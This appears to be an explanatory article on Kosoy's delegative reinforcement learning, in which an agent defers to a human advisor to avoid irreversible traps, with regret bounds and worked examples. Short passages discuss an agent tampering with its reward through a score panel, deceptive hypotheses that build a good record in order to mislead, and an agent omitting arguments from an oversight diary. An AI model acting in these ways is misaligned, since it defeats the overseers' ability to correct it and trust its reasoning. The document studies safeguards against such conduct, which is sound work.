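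If the advisor favours the best action, a learner can use the record of the advisor's choices to find it. Suppose the advisor picks the paying action 19% of the time and each of the other nine 9% of the time. A learner that copies the advisor perfectly loses 0.81 per step on average. A learner that counts the advisor's choices and plays the most frequent one will eventually lose nothing, but it has to assume that the advisor's most frequent choice is the best action.

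Kosoy's work began with an assumption of this kind. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a forerunner of the 2019 paper, describes an earlier setting in which only the advisor could see the reward and the optimal action had to be the advisor's most likely choice. When the agent can see the reward too, the advisor only needs to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. The agent can then learn which of the advisor's actions are worth repeating, but this helps only if it stops deferring.

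## How does an agent that delegates only when unsure reach sublinear regret?

An agent can stop deferring without falling into a trap only if it knows that an action is safe before trying it. Kosoy's agent learns this by predicting what the advisor might do. An ε-sane advisor takes only safe actions, so any action the advisor might take in a state is safe there. The agent takes an action itself when it is confident that the advisor might take it, and delegates otherwise.

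### A list of hypotheses

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs an environment, which gives the probability of every move between states, with an advisor policy, which gives the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. All the hypotheses share finite sets of states and actions, a starting state and a reward for each state. The agent therefore knows each state's reward, but not how to get there. In each hypothesis, the advisor must be ε-sane for the environment. One hypothesis is true, and the agent begins by giving each a probability of 1/N.

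Take a machine with two buttons, a and b, where b always pays 0.5. The agent has two hypotheses:

- If the machine is generous, button a always pays 1. The advisor presses a just over 10% of the time and b otherwise.
- If the machine is fragile, button a breaks it, and it never pays again. The advisor always presses b.

The advisor is ε-sane for ε = 0.1 in both cases, since pressing b on a generous machine loses only half a unit of reward each time. The agent learns nothing by pressing b, which gives the same reward on both machines, and pressing a could be fatal. If it always defers and the machine is generous, it loses 0.45 per step forever.

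### The algorithm

Kosoy adapts posterior sampling, a method that dates from 1933. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a regret bound for it in MDPs in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. At the start of each episode, their learner draws a model of the environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the optimal policy for that model until the episode ends. It uses a model with a 30% chance of being right in about 30% of episodes, so it explores without a separate rule for exploration. With S states, A actions and episodes of τ steps, its expected regret over T steps is at most of order τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

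On the two-button machine, this learner has an even chance of drawing the generous hypothesis at the start and pressing a at once. Kosoy adds a check before each action and removes the resets between episodes. The agent divides time into intervals of m steps and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. On each step, it looks up a long-run optimal action for the drawn hypothesis, choosing one that the advisor would take with probability above ε if that hypothesis were true.
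3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still on the list. If there is any hypothesis under which the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
4. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It then updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

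If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis before the interval ends, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates when no such action exists.

The check in step 3 takes none of the advisor's time, because the agent consults only its own models of the advisor. An action fails the check only if the advisor's probability of taking it is exactly zero, so an action that the advisor would take once in a million steps passes.

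Suppose the effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ) is 10,000. Kosoy's formulas, given below, then set η to about 0.14 and m to about 7 for this machine. When the agent draws the fragile hypothesis, it selects b. The advisor might press b on either machine, so the agent presses it without asking. When the agent draws the generous hypothesis, it selects a. The advisor would never press a on a fragile machine, so the agent delegates.

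If the advisor then presses a, the machine cannot be fragile, so the agent stops delegating and presses a from then on. If the advisor presses b, the generous hypothesis becomes slightly less likely, because the advisor presses b with probability 0.9 on a generous machine and 1 on a fragile one. After 18 such presses, the probability of the generous hypothesis is 0.13, which is below η, so the agent discards that hypothesis and presses b forever.

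On a fragile machine, that is the right decision, and the agent has lost nothing. On a generous machine, there is a 15% chance (0.9^18) that the advisor presses b 18 times in a row, and the agent then loses 0.5 per step for the rest of the run. This adds about 750 to its expected cumulative regret, while learning adds only about 15. An agent that always defers loses 4,500.

With a longer horizon, the formulas lower η and the agent gives the advisor more chances. The table assumes that the machine is generous.

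| | H = 10,000 | H = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold η | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Delegations before the agent gives up on button a | 18 | 41 |
| Chance that it gives up wrongly | 15% | 1.3% |
| Its normalised regret | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| Normalised regret from always deferring | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Kosoy's algorithm avoids resets by using intervals of fixed length, but this isn't the only way. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) study a learner that has no advisor and decides at random when to draw a new model. They prove a bound of the same form as that of Osband and colleagues, except that τ is the time it takes to measure a policy's average reward accurately.

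### What the theorem guarantees

Kosoy's Theorem 1 holds for any threshold η between 0 and 1 and any interval length m. The agent's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C × [ηN + t̄/m + √((1−γ) m ln N / η) + (1−γ) m ln N (1/ε + A) / η²].

Here A is the number of actions and C is a constant that is the same for every problem. Kosoy proves that C exists but does not calculate it.

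The bias term t̄ measures how much reward an agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. For a single hypothesis, t is the fastest rate at which V(s), the normalised value of a state, changes with the discount factor, over all states and all discount factors between γ and 1. A safe but mistaken action loses at most about t units of cumulative reward, and t̄ is the average of t over the hypotheses. For the two-button machine, t̄ is below 1.

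In a larger environment, t depends on how quickly the starting position stops mattering. Suppose that under the optimal policy the state probabilities are within Fλ^n of their long-run pattern after n steps, and that the longest repeating cycle has P steps. Then t is at most F(1+λ)/(1−λ) + P, which is 20 when F = 1, λ = 0.9 and P = 1.

Each term in the brackets has its own source, and the designer cannot shrink all of them at once.

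| Term | Source of the loss | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| ηN | Discarding the true hypothesis | A lower η |
| t̄/m | Ending intervals in a poor position | Longer intervals |
| √((1−γ) m ln N / η) | Following a wrong hypothesis | Shorter intervals, a higher η |
| (1−γ) m ln N (1/ε + A) / η² | Delegating | Shorter intervals, a higher η |

Kosoy balances the four terms by making η proportional to H^(−1/4) and m proportional to H^(1/4). The losses from discarding the truth and from poor positions are then both of order H^(−1/4). The other two terms depend on (1−γ)m, which is of order H^(−3/4). One scales as the square root of (1−γ)m/η, and the other as (1−γ)m/η². Both are also of order H^(−1/4), so all four terms shrink at the same rate.

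A more cautious threshold, with η proportional to H^(−1/3), would make the delegation term shrink only as H^(−1/12) if the intervals stayed the same. At a horizon of 100 million, that factor is 0.22, compared with 0.01 for Kosoy's threshold.

The exact settings are

η = [(1−γ) ln N (1/ε + A)(t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) / √N,

m = [(t̄ + 1)³ / ((1−γ) ln N (1/ε + A))]^(1/4) / √N, rounded to a whole number.

With these settings, Corollary 1 states that the normalised regret under every hypothesis on the list is less than

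C′ × Ξ × (1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t̄ + 1)]^(1/4).

Kosoy does not calculate the constant C′ either. The corollary bounds the regret for each hypothesis, whereas Theorem 1 bounds only the average over hypotheses. Because regret is never negative, the regret for any one hypothesis is at most N times the average, which puts an extra factor of N into Ξ.

The discount factor must meet two conditions. First, 1−γ must be at most (t̄ + 1)³ × min(ε, 1/A) / (N² ln N), so that the formula for m doesn't produce intervals shorter than about one step. Second, γ must be close enough to 1 that, under every hypothesis, the long-run optimal actions are also optimal at γ. For example, an agent too short-sighted to benefit from a slow investment would fail this condition.

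The corollary also limits delegation. The probability of more than K delegations is at most

C′ × [Ξ(1−γ)^(1/4) + (N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + A)³ / (1−γ))^(1/4) / K].

The first part does not depend on K. It accounts for runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis, after which the proof does not limit how often the agent delegates. The delegation bound of order (1−γ)^(−1/4) therefore holds only with high probability and only at long horizons.

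### Why the delegations run out

The proof treats delegation as a way to gain information. Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and it equals ln N when N hypotheses are equally likely, or about 0.69 for two. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so if every delegation reduces it by at least a fixed amount on average, the expected number of delegations is bounded.

When the agent delegates, the advisor takes the agent's intended action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis, but never takes it under some other hypothesis on the agent's list. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, because the agent has discarded any that are less probable.

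Now consider the agent's overall forecast, the probability of this action averaged over all its hypotheses. If the forecast is close to zero, the drawn hypothesis differs from it noticeably. If the forecast is well above zero, the hypothesis that rules the action out differs from it noticeably. Either way, a hypothesis with a real chance of being true disagrees with the forecast, so the agent can expect to learn something from watching the advisor. For ε = 0.1, the guaranteed amount is smallest when the forecast is about 3.7%. In general, Kosoy shows that the expected information from a delegation is at least

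η × ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which is close to 0.37 × ηε when ε is small. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most ln N divided by this amount, which is of order ln N/(ηε).

This step contains no unknown constant. For two hypotheses and ε = 0.1, a threshold of 0.143 ensures that each delegation provides at least 0.0054 units of information, so the agent delegates at most 128 times on average. With the threshold for H = 100 million, the limit is about 1,280. The two-button agent needs far fewer delegations, because all its uncertainty is gone once the advisor presses a.

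The bound depends on the number of actions because of the case in which the agent has already discarded the drawn hypothesis. In that case, the agent delegates only if, for every action, there is a remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it. With A actions, the agent's forecast must give at least one of them a probability of 1/A or more. Some remaining hypothesis rules that action out, so the advisor's choice is again informative.

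### Where the rest of the regret comes from

These calculations assume that the agent never discards the true hypothesis. To justify this, Kosoy first analyses an imaginary agent that is warned when it is about to discard the true hypothesis, and from then on knows which hypothesis is true. This agent never takes an unsafe action. Kosoy then accounts for the probability that such a warning is ever needed.

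That chance is small because the agent's probabilities are accurate on average. A hypothesis with a probability below η is true less than a fraction η of the time, and the agent can discard at most N−1 hypotheses, so the total chance is at most η(N−1). The real agent gets no warning when this happens and might then do anything, including enter a trap, so Kosoy counts such a run as a complete loss, which gives the term ηN.

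The agent can therefore still enter a trap. With two hypotheses, the proof allows an average chance of up to 14% at a horizon of 10,000 and 1.4% at 100 million. The chance over the whole run goes to zero as the horizon grows, but slowly. A designer could make the agent safer by lowering η, but the agent would then delegate more. With η at zero, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true could force the agent to delegate. Kosoy describes discarding such hypotheses as a way to let the agent take calculated risks.

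The remaining regret has a long-term part and a short-term part. The long-term part comes from the state in which each interval ends. The imaginary agent and the advisor both take only safe actions, so the agent's expected long-run average reward never falls. But the agent may end an interval in a less favourable state, which lowers its later reward by at most about 2t units. About H/m intervals fit into the effective horizon, so the total loss is at most about 2tH/m, or 2t/m after normalising. A warehouse robot that changed its plan every ten steps might spend all its time crossing the floor, but if it changed its plan every thousand steps, the crossings would take up little of its time.

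The short-term part is the reward lost during the intervals. To measure it, Kosoy introduces a lucky agent, which behaves like the imaginary agent until an interval begins and then draws the true hypothesis. The lucky agent follows an optimal policy except when it delegates, and Kosoy counts any interval with a delegation as completely lost. Since the ordinary draw picks the true hypothesis with probability at least η, the lucky agent is at most 1/η times as likely to delegate in an interval as the imaginary agent. It therefore loses at most about ln N/(η²ε) intervals. Each interval accounts for at most (1−γ)m of the total reward, and multiplying this by the number of lost intervals gives the delegation term.

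The imaginary agent may do worse than the lucky one because it draws a wrong hypothesis. If the choice of hypothesis affects the reward, the rewards help show which hypothesis is true. An interval in which the expected gap between the two agents is g per step yields at least 2ηg² units of information. If η = 0.143 and g = 0.1, that is about 0.0029 units, so an agent with two hypotheses can have at most about 240 such intervals before it has no uncertainty left. Summing over all intervals gives the square-root term.

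### The bound in numbers

The two-button machine has N = 2, ε = 0.1 and A = 2. With t̄ rounded up to 1 for simplicity, the condition on γ requires 1−γ to be at most 8 × 0.1 / (4 × 0.69), or 0.29, so any effective horizon above 3.5 steps satisfies it. The table gives the terms of Theorem 1 at two much longer horizons.

| | H = 10,000 | H = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold η | 0.143 | 0.0143 |
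| Interval length m | 7 | 70 |
| Discarding the truth | 0.286 C | 0.0286 C |
| Poor positions | 0.143 C | 0.0143 C |
| Wrong hypotheses | 0.058 C | 0.0058 C |
| Delegating | 0.286 C | 0.0286 C |
| Bound on average normalised regret | 0.77 C | 0.077 C |
| Bound for either hypothesis alone | 1.54 C | 0.154 C |

Every term falls by a factor of ten when the horizon grows by a factor of 10,000. Normalised regret can never exceed 1, so the bound for a single hypothesis is informative only if C is below 0.65 at the shorter horizon, or below 6.5 at the longer one. The corresponding bounds on cumulative regret are 15,400 C and 15.4 million C.

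In Corollary 1, the same bounds are 0.57 C′ and 0.057 C′. The constant C′ includes the factor from summing the four terms, so here it would have to be about 2.7 times C. The corollary also bounds the probability of more than 100,000 delegations at the longer horizon by about 0.07 C′.

The agent's actual regret on a generous machine was 0.08 and 0.007. If C is around 1, the bound is about twenty times these values. This is expected because the theorem covers every list of two hypotheses with the same ε, A and t̄.

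### Longer lists of hypotheses

The factor Ξ grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), and the required horizon grows with the fourth power of Ξ. The next table keeps ε, A and t̄ as before, sets C′ to 1, and shows the effective horizon at which the corollary's bound on normalised regret falls to 0.1.

| Hypotheses N | Ξ | Effective horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 11 million |
| 10 | 86 | 550 billion |
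| 100 | 3,200 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

At a million steps per second, the horizon for 100 hypotheses would take about 35,000 years. If C′ were 10, every horizon in the table would be 10,000 times longer. Even 100 hypotheses is not many, since an agent that is unsure about ten separate yes-or-no facts needs 1,024 to cover all the combinations.

A designer who needs the guarantee to hold only on average over the list of hypotheses can drop the extra factor of N. For 100 hypotheses, the horizon then falls to about 11 billion steps.

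Kosoy also published a variant of the analysis on a forum. It uses a sharper inequality for the information in the rewards, which replaces 1/η with N in the term for following wrong hypotheses. The resulting bound on average regret is of order

(1−γ)^(1/4) × N^(1/2) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (1/ε + A)^(1/4) × (t̄ + 1)^(1/3).

Kosoy presented this bound as having a better dependence on N but a worse dependence on t̄ than an earlier forum version. It does not improve on the published corollary, whose bound, averaged over the list, has the same N^(1/2) and powers of only 1/4 for ln N and t̄ + 1. The dependence on the horizon is also unchanged. The sharper inequality makes the term for wrong hypotheses shrink faster than the others, but the remaining three still balance at (1−γ)^(1/4). Improving this rate would require reducing the regret from delegating, discarding the true hypothesis or switching plans.

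In *Entropic Regret I* (2018), Kosoy tries to replace N with finer measures of what the agent has to learn. One is the entropy of the agent's initial probabilities. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is 6.9. If one hypothesis has a probability of 99% and the rest share the remaining 1%, the entropy is only about 0.13. Kosoy argues that a generally intelligent agent should favour simple hypotheses, so a bound that treats all hypotheses as equally likely misses much of what such an agent could do.

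So far this approach has produced bounds only for environments without traps. *Dimensional regret without resets* (2018) reports that normalised regret in deterministic environments falls as (1−γ)^(1/2) with resets and (1−γ)^(1/3) without them. It extends that work with a bound that depends on measures of the environment's complexity instead of the number of states and actions. Kosoy meant it as a step towards the same kind of result for delegation.

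Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's bound as linear in the number of states, but that number does not appear in Theorem 1. A larger environment affects the bound only if it requires more hypotheses or increases the loss from recoverable mistakes. If the agent learns in one state which hypothesis is true, it also knows how to act in states it has never visited.

### What the agent has to know in advance

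The agent can rely on this ability to generalise only if its list of hypotheses contains the true one. Suppose the two-button machine has a light, and pressing a gives a reward of 1 when the light is green but breaks the machine when it is red. A sane advisor knows this and presses a only on green. The agent's list still contains just the two original hypotheses, neither of which includes the light. The first time the advisor presses a, the agent rules out the fragile hypothesis and stops delegating. It then presses a when the light turns red and breaks the machine.

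Observations may also contradict every hypothesis at once. Bayes' rule then requires a division by zero, and the theorem doesn't cover what the agent should do. Kosoy suggests that the agent might return to giving all hypotheses equal probability.

Rohin Shah raised this dependence on the list in the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* (2019) and the discussion below it. He suggested that having the right hypotheses might be the main difficulty. Kosoy replied that any highly capable agent already needs a rich set of hypotheses, including models of people, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. Shah doubted this because he expected many more hypotheses to support capable behaviour than safe behaviour.

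Kosoy also argued that delegation protects against a hypothesis that predicts well for a long time and then leads the agent to a disastrous action. If the true hypothesis has predicted equally well, both are still on the list when they finally disagree. The agent then delegates, and the advisor's choice counts as evidence against the bad hypothesis. This defence, too, requires the true hypothesis to be on the list.

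The restriction to finitely many states matters, as an environment constructed by Kosoy shows. It has three actions, a, b and "commit", and the agent receives no reward until it commits. If it commits after n steps, it receives a reward on each of the next n steps equal to the fraction of the first n steps that it spent on a. In a second environment, the fraction spent on b counts instead. One wrong choice between a and b loses only about one step's reward in total, so an advisor might toss a coin between them and still seem sane. The agent then can't tell the two environments apart from the rewards or the advisor's behaviour until it commits, when it is too late to change the fraction. Whatever it does, it loses at least half the available reward in one of the two. The environment has to keep count of all the past actions, which no MDP with finitely many states can do for unlimited n.

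Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm updates and checks every hypothesis on every step, and it needs an optimal policy for each one it draws. Plaut and colleagues point out that updating the probabilities this way is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list.

The designer also has to choose the horizon in advance, since both η and m depend on γ. Suppose the designer sets up the two-button agent for a horizon of 10,000 steps but runs it for 100 million. It still has a 15% chance of giving up on a generous machine, so its expected regret is about 7.5 million. With settings chosen for the longer horizon, it would be about 670,000. No fixed η gives sublinear regret here, just as the gambler's fixed trial of 50 plays didn't.

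The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Kosoy's work, acknowledged in *New paper* (2019) that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". It described the aim as a path towards learning systems that keep a human involved and have formal guarantees.

Shah also asked whether the method is any safer than having a person review every action, or whether it mainly provides the same safety with fewer reviews. Kosoy answered that the current version more or less does the second, with a rather conservative reviewer. The agent can combine the advisor's best choices more consistently than the advisor does, but it cannot safely use an action that the advisor would never take.

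## How good must the advisor be?

Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe because the advisor might take it, so its guarantee depends on what the designer can assume about the advisor. In 2017, before the theorem in the previous section, Kosoy proved regret bounds under three assumptions.

### An advisor who reveals the goal

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent sees no rewards. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, and the agent must learn what is worth doing from the advisor's choices. The action the advisor is most likely to choose must therefore be the best one.

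Kosoy rates the advisor by a number β. If an action loses a share L of the most that any policy could earn over the whole run, the advisor must be at least exp(βL) times as likely to take the best action as to take that one. The theorem requires β to grow faster than H^(2/3), where H is the effective horizon.

In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1, one gives 0, and one leads to a trap. Taking the action that gives 0 once loses about 1/H of the total reward, while the trap loses nearly all of it. The table shows the borderline case, β = H^(2/3).

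| Effective horizon H | β | Best action compared with the useless one | Trap action compared with the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.11 times as likely | 4 × 10^(−44) times as likely |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.01 times as likely | 10^(−4343) times as likely |

This advisor can choose nearly at random between the good action and the useless one, but must almost never enter the trap. Ignoring constants, detecting a 1% difference in how often the advisor picks each action takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 observations. If the agent doesn't know which of the three actions is which, it delegates about that many times, counts the advisor's choices and repeats the most frequent one from then on.

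The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the agent acts for itself whenever it finds an action with an expected loss below H^(−1/x)/β, for some number x. Over about H steps, these losses add up to H^(1−1/x)/β. A smaller x reduces this total but makes the agent delegate more often, on up to about H^(2/x) steps. Each delegation loses about 1/β because the advisor is imperfect, so delegation loses up to about H^(2/x)/β in total. The two totals are equal at x = 3, where both are H^(2/3)/β, so they go to zero only if β grows faster than H^(2/3).

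Some ordinary advisors exceed this minimum. If rewards depend only on the latest step, an advisor might choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward). An action with reward 1 is then 2.7 times as likely as one with reward 0, whatever the horizon, which makes β proportional to H. So normalised regret is of order H^(−1/3) and cumulative regret is of order H^(2/3), the rate that Kosoy quotes for this setting. At a horizon of a million, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10,000 units of lost reward and 10,000 delegations.

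The theorem also covers environments that are not MDPs, and Kosoy extends it to advisors who are unsure about the environment. The agent then does as well as anyone could, judged by the advisor's beliefs. This requires that the agent is right to treat those beliefs as calibrated, meaning that events the advisor gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

### An advisor who is merely sane

If the agent can observe the rewards, the advisor can be as weak as the one in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, who avoids traps and takes a nearly optimal action with probability above ε. In the three-action example, the advisor could take the useless action 90% of the time.

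Kosoy calls this a much weaker assumption, which is true for ordinary mistakes. It is slightly stronger for traps, because the sane advisor must never enter one, whereas the earlier advisor could with a tiny probability.

"Nearly optimal" is also a little easier to satisfy than the 2019 theorem's condition. Suppose a robot has two parcels to deliver, worth 1 and 2 points, ten steps apart. Delivering the 1-point parcel first postpones one point by ten steps, which loses about 10/H points, or 0.001 when the horizon H is 10,000. This loss goes to zero as the horizon grows, so either order meets the 2017 post's condition, but only the better order meets the 2019 one. A 30-step detour meets neither condition, because it loses the same amount at any horizon.

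Under the weaker assumption, cumulative regret is of order H^(3/4), or about 32,000 at a horizon of a million, compared with 10,000 when the advisor reveals the goal. The result also covers a narrower range of environments, only MDPs with finitely many states. Kosoy's "commit" example shows why some restriction is necessary.

Both results extend to infinite lists of hypotheses, but there Kosoy proves only that normalised regret goes to zero, without saying how fast.

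### An advisor who cannot prevent a catastrophe

A sane advisor never gives up long-run value, which is hard if a disaster is already on its way. Suppose a boiler has a small chance of exploding on every step until someone closes the right valve. Every delay risks a permanent loss, so a sane advisor must go straight to the valve. An advisor who can do that hardly needs the agent. In the merely sane advisor post, Kosoy calls the assumption unrealistic for humans and unsuitable for modelling an AI meant to prevent catastrophes.

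Kosoy's next result divides the states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe may strike with probability up to δ per step, and the advisor may make an arbitrary mistake with probability up to δ. Apart from these mistakes, the advisor must avoid actions that lose long-run value and must take the right action against the danger with probability above ε. Once the danger has passed, the advisor must be fully sane.

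Let τ be the average number of steps that the best policy needs to end the danger. If τ is much shorter than the horizon, and a catastrophe would typically strike well before the horizon, the agent's normalised regret is of order

δ × τ^(1/4) × H^(3/4).

The agent may spend about τ^(1/4) × H^(3/4) more steps in danger than the best policy would, and each extra step carries a risk of δ.

For a fixed δ, this bound gets worse as the horizon grows, because an agent with a longer horizon takes longer to decide. With τ = 16 and a horizon of a million, the agent may spend about 63,000 extra steps in danger, so the bound is useful only if δ is well below 1 in 63,000.

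The result can still help where the advisor alone would fail. In one of Kosoy's examples, someone must enter an n-digit binary code to end the danger, and confirming a wrong code causes the catastrophe at once. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but recognises the right code once it is complete and then confirms it with probability ε. The agent has a list of candidate codes. Kosoy sets δ to n^(−5) and the horizon to n^6.

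| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10^12 | 10^24 |
| Risk per step, δ | 10^(−10) | 10^(−20) |
| Best policy's risk of catastrophe | 10^(−8) | 10^(−16) |
| Bound on the agent's risk, ignoring constants | 32% | 10% |
| Advisor's risk when acting alone | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The advisor would need about 2^n steps to guess the code by chance. The agent can type a candidate and let the advisor confirm it, much as a manager can approve a good plan without being able to devise one. Even so, the guaranteed bound on risk falls so slowly that reaching 10% requires a horizon of 10^24 steps.

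The next table compares the three assumptions.

| | Advisor reveals the goal | Merely sane advisor | Catastrophe mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advisor's permanent mistakes | Vanishingly rare | None | Up to δ per step while in danger |
| How often the advisor acts well | Best action is the most likely | Probability above ε | Probability above ε |
| Environment | General | Finite MDP | Finite MDP with dangerous and safe states |
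| Normalised regret | H^(−1/3), if β is proportional to H | H^(−1/4) | δτ^(1/4)H^(3/4) |

### When someone tampers with the reward or the advice

The agent may also reach what Kosoy calls a corrupt state, in which it can no longer trust its reward or its advisor. Someone might cut the agent off from its advisor, manipulate the advisor or take the advisor's place. The agent might also gain control of its own reward signal.

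Delegation deals with them in the same way as with traps. In each hypothesis, the agent replaces all the corrupt states with a single state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0. It then runs the usual algorithm. The regret bound remains of order H^(−1/4), provided that three things hold while the agent is in uncorrupted states:

- The advisor is sane there and never takes an action that might lead to a corrupt state.
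- The agent can act essentially optimally without risking corruption.
- All the hypotheses agree on the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot discovers a panel that lets it set its own score. Using the panel may be a legitimate way to earn points, or it may corrupt the reward. A sane advisor would use the panel with a probability above ε, say 0.1, under the first hypothesis and would never use it under the second. The robot therefore delegates when it considers using the panel. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of the first falls to about 9% after 22 delegations in which the advisor leaves the panel alone.

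The robot learns this from the advisor's behaviour, because the score would look excellent after the tampering. But the robot needs a hypothesis in which the panel is corrupting, and an advisor who has never been tempted by it.

The version for an agent that sees no rewards requires even more of the advisor, who must avoid corruption as if the agent would do as much harm as possible afterwards. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, since by then the agent may have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

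Rohin Shah objected that a guarantee is not much progress if it requires the advisor never to explore anywhere that tampering could occur. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards, and Shah agreed that it should not. Kosoy conceded that real corruption comes in degrees, and that a real advisor would avoid most but not all of it. The model does not cover an advisor whom the agent wears down through a series of small concessions.

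### Hypotheses that turn at a critical moment

Shah also worried less about an AI causing a catastrophe by accident than about one doing so on purpose. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance, if one looks at the whole agent. An agent that seizes its reward signal lacks the right model of corruption. An agent also acts from ignorance when it causes a catastrophe by trusting a hypothesis with a long record of correct predictions. Kosoy also considers hypotheses that behave like agents with their own aims and build up a good record in order to mislead.

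Delegation protects against these because the agent delegates once the bad hypothesis and the true one disagree. They must disagree about the advisor, because a hypothesis under which a disastrous action is best has to give the advisor a probability above ε of taking it, while the true hypothesis gives zero. One refusal by the advisor may be weak evidence, but the agent keeps delegating such decisions until it has discarded one of the two hypotheses.

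But the agent may already have discarded the true hypothesis by then. If it favours simple hypotheses, as Kosoy thinks it should, a bad hypothesis might start out much more likely than the true one. With two hypotheses and the thresholds for the two-button machine, the agent would discard the true one immediately if the bad one were 8 times as likely at a horizon of 10,000, or 128 times as likely at 100 million. Kosoy acknowledges that the defence can fail if the bad hypothesis becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

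It also covers only harm the agent does through its actions. Kosoy separately treats the possibility that the agent's computations affect the world in other ways, such as by exploiting a hardware fault.

### What if the advisor slips?

A commenter called Tom raised an obvious difficulty with *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the advisor has any chance of entering a trap, so does an agent that relies on the advisor. A fixed chance p of being trapped adds about p × H to regret over a horizon of H, so regret grows linearly with H.

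Kosoy replied that the agent and the advisor both use a different policy for each horizon, and that the chance of being trapped goes to zero as the horizon grows, so p × H can be sublinear. Tom accepted that an advisor might well take more care when more is at stake.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it requires an extremely careful advisor. By the borderline formula, an advisor who takes the trap action once in a million choices is good enough only for a horizon of about 50 steps. Yet by a simple count, an agent with a horizon of a million steps delegates about 10,000 times, so the same advisor would create a total risk of only about 1%. The theorem requires far more care because a single number, β, covers both kinds of mistake. β has to be large enough for a loss of 1/H to affect the advisor's choices, and a β that large makes the advisor astronomically unlikely to take the trap action.

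Tom's worry applies again if the advisor's error rate never falls, even by the simple count. Over a horizon of a billion steps, the agent delegates about a million times and should expect one fatal error from the advisor.

Michael Cohen questioned whether the result for the merely sane advisor covers traps. One of its proofs assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state, discarding any that aren't. Cohen suspected that this limits the theorem to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always return to a state it has left. But in Kosoy's two-state example, the proof keeps the trap because the agent can reach it from the start, even though it can't get back.

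Cohen also questioned the post's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning. This objection is right, because the bounds for communicating MDPs do not require episodes.

### Can a person tell what is catastrophic?

An advisor can avoid traps only by recognising them, and this may be hardest when the agent is most capable. Jessica Taylor gave the example of an AI that is partway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to an advisor who does not understand reactors. The advisor might have acted sanely if left alone from the start, but now faces a situation they would never have created.

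Kosoy's answer is a shared diary in which the advisor writes down their reasoning before acting on any complicated plan. The agent has to do the same, since it may only behave as the advisor might. The advisor would never start a reactor without an explanation they understood, so the agent wouldn't either. Kosoy gave Shah a similar answer about an advisor who fails to see that a complicated gadget is a self-replicating robot.

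Kosoy doesn't think the diary is enough by itself. The agent could write down every argument the advisor might have thought of for a plan and leave out all the arguments against it. The theorems also don't model the diary.

The advisor must also be ready to take over on any step, which no person can do if the agent acts many times a second. The designer could let the advisor choose the actions for several steps at once, but with ten actions, a block of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences. Kosoy notes that treating each sequence as a single action would make the regret bound exponentially worse.

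### Learning from a mistaken or hostile advisor

Kosoy's agent always assumes that the advisor is sane. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) used simulated bandits to test how much such trust hurts a learner's performance when it is misplaced. Their learner cannot delegate. It plays alongside an advisor and sees the advisor's outcomes but not its actions. It starts with a list of 500 possible bandits, usually with 50 actions each, and uses posterior sampling.

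With a reliable advisor, the benefit depends on how much the outcomes reveal:

- If the best action has the same pattern of payoffs in every bandit on the list, the outcomes reveal nothing. A learner that studied only the advisor's outcomes had linear regret.
- If the patterns differ, 2,000 outcomes seen in advance gave the learner almost zero regret from the start. When it could learn from only one outcome per step, its own or the advisor's, choosing the more informative one reduced regret at step 2,000 by 12% and 8% compared with learners that always used the same source.
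- If the best action in the true bandit always gives the same distinctive payoff, five outcomes in advance were enough for zero regret. A learner that chose its source on each step had 99% less regret after 500 steps than ordinary posterior sampling.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove a regret bound proportional to the square root of the learner's remaining uncertainty about which action is best. Outcomes that remove three quarters of this uncertainty therefore halve the bound.

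They then made the advisor unreliable while the learner went on trusting it. A mistaken advisor, which sometimes picks a random wrong action, was at worst no help. As it chose correctly more often, the learner's average regret went to zero, though more slowly than with a perfect advisor. A hostile advisor mixes in outcomes that point to the wrong bandit. When it was seldom honest, the learner's regret was higher than with no advice.

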